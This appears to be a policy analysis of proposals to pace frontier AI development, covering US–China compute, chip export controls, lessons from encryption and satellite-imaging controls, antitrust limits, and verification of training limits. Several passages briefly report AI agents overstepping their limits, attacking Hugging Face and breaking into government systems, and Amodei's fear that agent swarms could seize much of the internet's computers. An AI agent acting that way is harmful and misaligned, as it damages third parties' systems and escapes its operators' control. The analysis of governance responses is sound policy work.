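American companies would lose some sales during the delay. ChinaTalk expects that the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers, though Chinese models would look most attractive in the first months, when the public gap was smallest. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) stresses this risk, citing estimates that some Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. It argues that a slowdown would give Chinese developers time to improve their chips and win users around the world. If businesses elsewhere have already built their products on a cheaper model, the country with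 the most capable one may not gain the most.

### The case that a compute advantage pays for pacing

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could probably pace its frontier AI research without losing its advantage over China. He defines pacing as running that research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the computing developers use for it, while continuing to sell and use AI. He assumes, rather than argues, that pacing is a good idea for safety. He thinks the United States could manage it because its nine times as much computing as China matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

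According to Parrack, more computing makes research faster because a developer can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. The work can't be divided perfectly, so he estimates that when both sides have equally good models, 3.5 times as much computing makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. American developers could therefore match China's speed with a fraction of their computing, or use twice as much as China for research and pull ahead, and put the rest toward safety and security.

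Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses. With China's total as 1 and America's as 9, China would have 0.5 left and the United States 8.5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run several AI systems to defend its networks for each one attacking them.

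He also thinks pacing might not slow developers much overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so steadier work might have got it just as far. Pacing would also give developers time to secure their systems. Without that security, a spy could wipe out most of the lead by stealing a model's weights.

If an American developer does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese competitor, it should gain nearly 11 months on that competitor every year. Over the past few years, however, the US lead has stayed around seven months or shrunk. Parrack's estimate applies to developers with equally good models, so work at the frontier may be harder than following, or copying may cancel out the difference in speed. Either explanation would make it harder for the United States to regain a lead it had given up.

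One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies stayed separate. By his ratio, an American company with a quarter of the US total would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, so pooling would shrink the American advantage but not remove it. Pooling would matter more if the American company also had to use computing power to serve customers, which a Chinese state project could avoid.

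Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was holding back. This is harder to answer, because his whole case depends on China staying short of chips. The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that measures the gap from public releases might learn several months late that China had pulled ahead, especially if China kept its best models secret. A limit that officials could lift quickly would reduce this danger.

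Neither analysis seems to have had a detailed published reply yet, but some IFP staff are more cautious about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, partly because a government might carry it out badly. They recommend preparing for pacing now and extending the lead over China to gain time in case it becomes necessary. That seems sensible, since these measures would help even if the United States never slowed down.

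A larger lead may not make politicians any more willing to use it, however. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She examines other advantages that people fear will let China catch up suddenly:

- **Talent:** of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese developers also pay roughly an eighth as much.
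- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips.
- **Data:** developers in both countries start from much the same internet text, and China's industry for specialised training data is less developed.

She argues persuasively that none of these would decide the outcome of a slowdown lasting a few months. Over a decade, cheap electricity and a large supply of engineers could matter much more.

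### What chip controls restrict

The United States restricts exports to China of the best AI chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American and Dutch governments began blocking sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, and the restrictions on memory followed in December 2024. The memory restrictions matter because Chinese factories can't make enough of it. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

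Chinese companies still get American computing power, and their largest source is renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, of a type meant for games and design that falls just below the legal limits. Other chips are smuggled. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, some under a made-up brand name.

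80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would cut China's computing to about a third of that total, which would set its progress back five to eight months by the earlier formula. No rule could remove them all, because many are already in China.

### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred substitutes

The best evidence that the export controls work is how few chips China makes for itself. Anthropic, which wants the controls tightened, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese developers also say a lack of computing power is one of their main problems. They have little reason to make American policy look effective, though complaining about shortages might help them get chips from their own government.

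Enforcement seems to matter as much as the rules. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of the servers no longer shipped to China may have stayed in those countries for Chinese companies to rent.

The controls probably pushed Chinese developers to use their chips better. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an analysis by two of its researchers concludes that the controls contributed to some of DeepSeek's memory savings and its use of synthetic training data. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found some of DeepSeek's methods "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025). He thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls,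 but thought controls might still be the best way to keep a lead.

Because DeepSeek published its methods, American developers, who have more chips, could use them too. Better algorithms therefore only partly make up for having fewer chips. ChinaTalk adds that developers with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find more of these methods themselves.

China's effort to make its own chips is a more serious long-term risk. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers now have strong reasons to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in one before the controls began, which weakens the claim that the controls caused the effort. The controls could still have strengthened it by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia. AI Futures Project's *Why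 America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. So the controls should stay effective through a slowdown of a year or two, but they are a poor basis for one that lasts a decade.

### The November 2026 rule and the bills behind it

The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November requires licences for large rentals of chips abroad. A week later, according to Lau and colleagues, the department added the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on this list need a licence to receive American technology. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips.

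Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that the same department had approved direct sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. If all 880,000 were as fast as an H100, they could complete about 27 training runs of 10^26 operations at once in three months. Delivering them could reduce the US lead more than a modest limit on US developers would.

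Members of Congress from both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both support doing so. The draft language draws on four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, so a later administration would need Congress's approval to allow either.

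## Did controls on encryption and satellite imaging help foreign competitors?

Long before the United States restricted AI chips, American companies warned that export limits would give their markets to foreign competitors. The warning can be checked against encryption software and imaging satellites, two technologies that private companies developed and the government restricted for security reasons. Foreign suppliers appeared in both industries, but American companies stayed among the leaders. They lost business mainly where the limits remained in place after foreign competitors could offer equally good products.

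### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, almost all the buyers were armed forces and governments, so the United States classed encryption as a munition (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Civilian uses grew in the 1970s. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own unclassified data, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get legal control over encryption research, but export control still gave it influence over what companies sold.

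Munitions faced much stricter export rules than dual-use goods. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, had to consider *foreign availability*, meaning whether foreigners could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department, which licensed munitions, could ignore this and block a sale even if the customer would buy from a German company instead. It also had no deadline for its decisions, and companies could not challenge them in court.

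The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested, found that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials examine and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials were trying to gain time because they accepted that they would eventually lose access to many messages.

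### How long a key could be

The strength of good encryption depends on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992, the government agreed to quickly approve exports of products that used certain algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

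In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The times in the table are our own calculations for that machine.

| Key length | Time to try every key | Export status |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | Quick approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits (DES) | About 2,750 years | Freer from 1997 for companies that promised government access; much freer from 1998 |
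| 128 bits | More than 10^25 years | Mostly free after a review from 2000 |

Specialised hardware was far faster. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, cracked DES in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government relaxed its limits on DES two months later, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

Even 40-bit encryption could hamper intelligence agencies. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, which it can't do well if it has to crack every message first.

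### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would allow strong encryption but still let the government listen in. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip would also have its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and decrypt the calls.

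The government made Clipper a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a telephone whose keys the US government held. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The administration then offered to permit exports in return for access to keys, as in the 1997 terms for DES.

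### Counting foreign products

The software industry argued that foreigners would supply whatever Americans couldn't. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been counting foreign encryption products since 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the company's survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999) and found 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 used algorithms that supported longer keys than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

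These counts exaggerated how easily a foreign product could replace an American one. When the National Research Council examined the earlier survey, Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than 10% of the products and was relying on brochures for the rest. Even the brochures and manuals revealed serious mistakes. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one came with a master password set by the supplier. American security programs were not clearly better, but most customers wanted encryption built into their ordinary office software. A 1996 government study found no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption.

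In the mid-1990s, a determined spy or criminal could already get good encryption, but an ordinary foreign business had few convenient alternatives to American software.

A few competitors benefited. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 advisory report on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market in about four years. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped it sell a much larger product. The advantage didn't last, because Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

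Nobody could say how much American companies lost overall. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another said $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. The larger figures count the full price of products in which encryption was a minor feature. Customers who rejected American bids might also have done so because of price, not export controls.

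### What the controls gained and what they cost

The controls did slow the spread of encryption. The National Research Council concluded this because American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies could fill the gap. But most Americans didn't use encryption either, though no law stopped them, so lack of interest explains part of the delay. Major powers developed their own systems, which the controls couldn't affect, so the intelligence gains must have come mostly from weaker states, businesses and individuals. Outsiders can't measure those gains because the results are secret. Diffie and Landau favoured wider use of encryption, but they still judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

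Export rules also weakened security for Americans, although Congress never voted to restrict encryption at home. Netscape could legally sell Americans a browser with strong encryption, but it limited the version on its website to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used that version because it was easier to get. Many other companies sold one weak product everywhere to avoid the expense of making two.

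The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and many people expected it to support the administration. It recommended promoting encryption widely, allowing exports of DES, and gradually relaxing the other controls.

### Why the government gave way

By the late 1990s, online shopping had made encryption a commercial necessity, and volunteers around the world were writing free software that no single company controlled. Philip Zimmermann's email program, Pretty Good Privacy, used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in type that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. The *Bernstein* and *Junger* free speech cases added to the legal risk to the export rules.

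Congress was also pressing for looser rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that in 1999 a Senate committee approved a bill to relax them, and five House committees had reported another. That September, the administration announced that it would relax the rules itself, which let it keep its legal authority. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the rules of January 2000 required a review before sale and reports afterwards. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. That June, the European Union dropped controls on trade among its members and with close partners, and the United States followed within weeks.

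American companies do not seem to have suffered lasting harm. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries. The United States had 304, nearly three times as many as Germany in second place, and its products were the most widely used. Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey had shown that export controls did nothing to reduce foreign availability. A count can't prove that, because nobody knows how many products foreigners would have made without the controls. The 2016 result also can't rule out that American companies would have suffered serious losses if the government had waited another ten years to relax the controls.

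### Security flaws that outlasted the rules

When a browser connects to a website, they agree on a type of encryption. In the 1990s, programmers included weak "export-grade" options so that American and foreign software could work together, and many websites still accepted them long after the export rules had changed. In 2015, researchers revealed FREAK, an attack in which someone intercepting the connection tricks the browser and website into using a weak key, then cracks it to read passwords. Dark Reading's *FREAK Out* reported that about a quarter of encrypted websites were potentially vulnerable.

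Researchers found two more attacks of this kind by March 2016. The team behind the latest, DROWN, said that the government had deliberately weakened three kinds of encryption in the 1990s and that all three endangered the internet decades later (CIO, *Latest attack against TLS shows the pitfalls of intentionally weakening encryption*). Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, concluded that the old rules now harmed even people with modern software. Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the weak options after 2000. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule that made companies weaken a model's security for foreign customers. Withholding a dangerous ability from those customers would not create the same problem.

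### Licences for private imaging satellites

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires a licence to operate a private American satellite that takes images of the Earth. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licence after consulting defence and foreign policy officials. Foreign competition influenced the policy from the start. France had sold satellite images since 1986, and Russia began selling sharper ones in 1992. A 1994 presidential directive favoured granting licences for imaging capabilities that foreign suppliers already sold or planned to sell.

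The main limit was on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. In 1999, the American satellite Ikonos became the first private satellite to take images at a resolution of about one metre. For years afterwards, American companies could sell most customers nothing sharper than 50 centimetres. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take images at 41 centimetres, but its owner had to reduce their detail for private buyers. The government relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres in 2014, allowing four times as many pixels for the same area.

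Officials can also order a company to temporarily stop imaging a place, a power known as *shutter control*. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the government instead bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the area for about $2 million a month. This avoided a legal fight and compensated the satellite's operator, but it would be much harder to do today because many companies sell such images.

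### Where foreign satellites gained

France, Israel, South Korea and China all developed satellites with a resolution of a metre or better. They would probably have done so even without the American limits, because governments want images that another country can't withhold. American companies continued to sell the sharpest optical images for most of this period. They also had a major customer in the US government, which signed ten-year contracts with two of them in 2010 worth up to $7.3 billion.

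American companies did worse where government limits fell behind the market. A 1996 law bars them from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. European satellites had offered half-metre images since 2012, but officials did not update the two-metre limit until 2020. A half-metre image has 16 times as many pixels as a two-metre image of the same area, so anyone who needed a clear picture of Israel or Gaza had good reason to buy from a foreign company.

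The effect of controls is less certain for radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. Images from German, Italian and Canadian radar satellites were on sale by 2008, but no American company launched a commercial radar satellite until 2018. Licensing limits may have discouraged American investors, but the foreign satellites also received a great deal of government funding.

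In 2020, NOAA rewrote its rules to tie restrictions to what others could sell:

- If foreign sources offer substantially the same images, the satellite gets only minimal conditions.
- If only other American companies offer them, officials can also order temporary limits on imaging.
- If nobody else offers them, officials can add further temporary conditions, normally for one year and for no more than three.

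NOAA's licence conditions expire after a set time, even if no foreign competitor has appeared. A restriction that ends only when a foreign equivalent appears lets the competitor enter the market first. The National Research Council had noticed this weakness in judging by current availability, since security officials looked at the foreign products already on sale while companies worried about the next ones. In 2023, NOAA removed 39 conditions from existing licences.

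### Applying the test to AI

The histories of encryption and satellite imaging suggest that controls work as long as foreigners lack an equivalent product and nobody can freely copy the controlled one. Because this evidence is about limits on sales and access, it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government limited AI training.

A closed model's weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but the developer doesn't give them to customers. An export control can therefore work as long as the developer prevents theft and foreigners have no equally capable model, a period that recent estimates put at four to nine months. The abandoned rule of January 2025 applied a similar test by exempting closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them, just as Zimmermann couldn't recall his encryption program.

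The comparison with encryption fails in two ways. First, encryption only has to be unbreakable, so a good German product protects a spy's messages as well as a good American one. AI models keep improving, and a model seven months behind the leader may lack one of its dangerous abilities. Second, Zimmermann's PGP ran on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs many expensive chips to serve a large number of users, so a country short of chips would gain less from stolen weights.

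Selling a model's answers is more like selling satellite images than selling encryption software, because the operator keeps the system and can refuse a customer. In March 2025, the US government cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days through an account it managed, and the June 2026 order took Anthropic's models offline just as quickly. But a competitor can improve its own model by training it on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and buyers of satellite images have no similar way to build a satellite.

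A rule like NOAA's would have required officials to compare Fable with GPT-5.5 before restricting it. If the two had the same abilities and no foreign model matched them, both would have faced the same conditions. If only Fable could do something dangerous, officials could have restricted it for a fixed time, though three years would be far too long for a lead that lasts months.

Officials would also struggle to decide which foreign models count as equivalent. Satellite image resolution is a single number, but a model such as Kimi K3 can lead at one task and trail far behind at another. A security rule should compare models on the particular ability that worries officials. Businesses may accept a weaker model, so a control can reduce sales while keeping a dangerous ability from an adversary. Any switch to Chinese models after the June order would be a loss of that kind.

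Chips pass the test most clearly, because nobody can download a chip and Chinese factories make few advanced ones. Buyers also need to purchase each new generation, whereas a copy of an encryption program kept working. The comparison with exported goods is weaker for rented chips, because they never enter China.

Communications satellites show how hardware controls can fail over a longer period. In 1999, Congress put commercial satellites and their parts under munitions export rules. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in 2013. China has the same reason to replace American chips, but its task is harder because the European company already knew how to build satellites, while China still lacks the best chipmaking machines.

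## Can rival states be bound by the same limits?

Chip controls slow a rival without its consent. A government that partly accepts the argument that domestic limits give rivals an advantage has other options. It can restrain its own developers only as far as its lead allows, coordinate with allies, promise restraint if the rival does the same, or seek a treaty. The last two depend on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

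### What each option needs

A government that acts alone can start at once and stop when it likes, but it needs a lead over its rival, because limiting its own developers shrinks that lead. Halving American developers' computing power would probably cut their lead of about seven months by three to five months. The government also has to keep the rival from stealing model weights or getting more chips.

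Coordination with allies makes it harder for a developer to escape the rules by moving, and it brings in countries that supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. It requires every ally to pass and enforce similar rules. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing at about 5%. Allies would therefore add little direct restraint on training, and their control over chipmaking matters more.

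An agreement among allies doesn't bind China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification that would lead to a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would cover more countries but would need the consent of both the United States and China.

A conditional promise is quicker to make than a treaty and easier to abandon. From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests and began it in September 1961. The United States resumed small underground tests within weeks, but needed until the following April to start a full series in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's explosions but not its preparations. A government that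 made such a promise about AI would need to keep its developers ready to speed up again.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries promise to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. China then gains one month on the United States every two months. If the Americans find out after six months, they still have a four-month lead, because China would need 14 months from the start of its cheating to catch up. If the United States cheats instead, its lead grows from seven months to ten over the same six months. China, as the follower, therefore has at least as much reason to want inspections. Automated research could let a cheating country gain ground much faster than in this simple calculation.

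A treaty is harder to leave and can include inspections and penalties, but both governments have to agree on exactly what it limits. In the United States, it also needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do.

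The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the signatories may have been thinking of that summer's government restrictions on models.

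Notebookcheck lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the letter's signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the letter as a protest by junior staff, but it did not commit either company to slowing down.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

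By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
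3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three steps immediately. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States would not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his conditions are the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic had called for in May, and better protection against model theft.

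Those conditions rest on Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. These are good questions about a lead of a few months, but they weaken Amodei's case less if automated research turns a short lead into a long one, as he fears.

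*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

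### How companies and governments responded

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development might need pacing to give society time to adapt. In September, he agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

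In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to go public. A slowdown could therefore preserve its position. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, because a law would take the final decisions away from the companies.

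President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese response was hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, though it sounds more like a government spokesperson's. He also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

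China had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps it short of chips. But the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties limiting both countries' nuclear weapons. Chip controls could also give Washington something to trade, although Amodei wants to keep them in place during any talks.

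### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei's second step could violate American antitrust law unless the government helps. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reason for them. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, a judgment only Congress can make.

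Agreements to slow technical progress have led to antitrust action before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that reduced harm, AI developers would be slowing down to prevent it. An American court might still find that they had replaced competition with a private agreement.

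The legal risk depends on what developers agree to:

- Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law. Courts have protected such lobbying since the 1960s, even when the law would reduce competition.
- They can probably share information about security flaws and develop common tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition.
- Each company can decide by itself to admit evaluators. An evaluator that works for several companies must avoid passing one company's plans to another.
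- A joint cap on training compute, or an agreed delay to new models, looks much more like an illegal limit on output.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the government can approve a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the section is about preparedness and expanding supply, so an agreement to slow AI development would be an awkward fit.

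The safest solution is for Congress to set the limit itself or to exempt a defined kind of agreement. Embedded evaluators can start work before Congress acts, and the White House accord already commits six companies to outside auditors.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". Both sides promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

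That channel could be useful soon. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, some of which got into Australian government systems. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick message could help, but only if Washington knew what had happened, and OpenAI needed a week to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

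On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The clearest result was about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control.

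This goes beyond the two countries' November 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions about nuclear weapons. But "major" is vague, and neither government has said how the other could check compliance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a retaliatory launch.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither government seems to have published a text of the agreement, so this is weak evidence of a real commitment. The same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*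 (2026).

It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's own November session apart from the leaders' meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far, they have agreed to talk, report incidents and keep people in charge of weapons, but they have announced no limits on how either country trains its models.

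### What inspectors could check

Rivals can enforce a limit on training only if each can detect a large violation in time to respond. Researchers have proposed several detection methods, which would work best together.

| What to check | Method | How mature it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Compare factory and sales records with serial numbers in data centres | The records exist, but there is no complete international register | Smuggled chips and secret production |
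| Sites and power use | Satellite images, heat measurements and electricity records | In use for finding and measuring large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Location of a chip | Time how long it takes to answer a trusted server | Early commercial software | Chips that are disconnected or altered |
| Training records | Repeat short, randomly chosen parts of a declared run | Laboratory research | Runs that the developer never declared |
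| Company practice | Resident inspectors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Familiar from banking and arms control | Work that a company hides from most of its staff |

The location test measures how quickly a chip answers a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has developed software for this, but the Chinese government questioned the company in 2025 about possible tracking and "backdoors" in its chips. China would probably reject a system that only Americans controlled.

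Checking training records is harder. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, while the developer records its data and settings. An inspector could then rerun the training between two snapshots and see whether the result matched the second. Small calculation differences between machines complicate the comparison, and the inspector needs access to material the developer wants to keep secret. A machine that both sides trusted could do the check and report only whether the developer had passed, but no government seems to have tried this at a frontier data centre.

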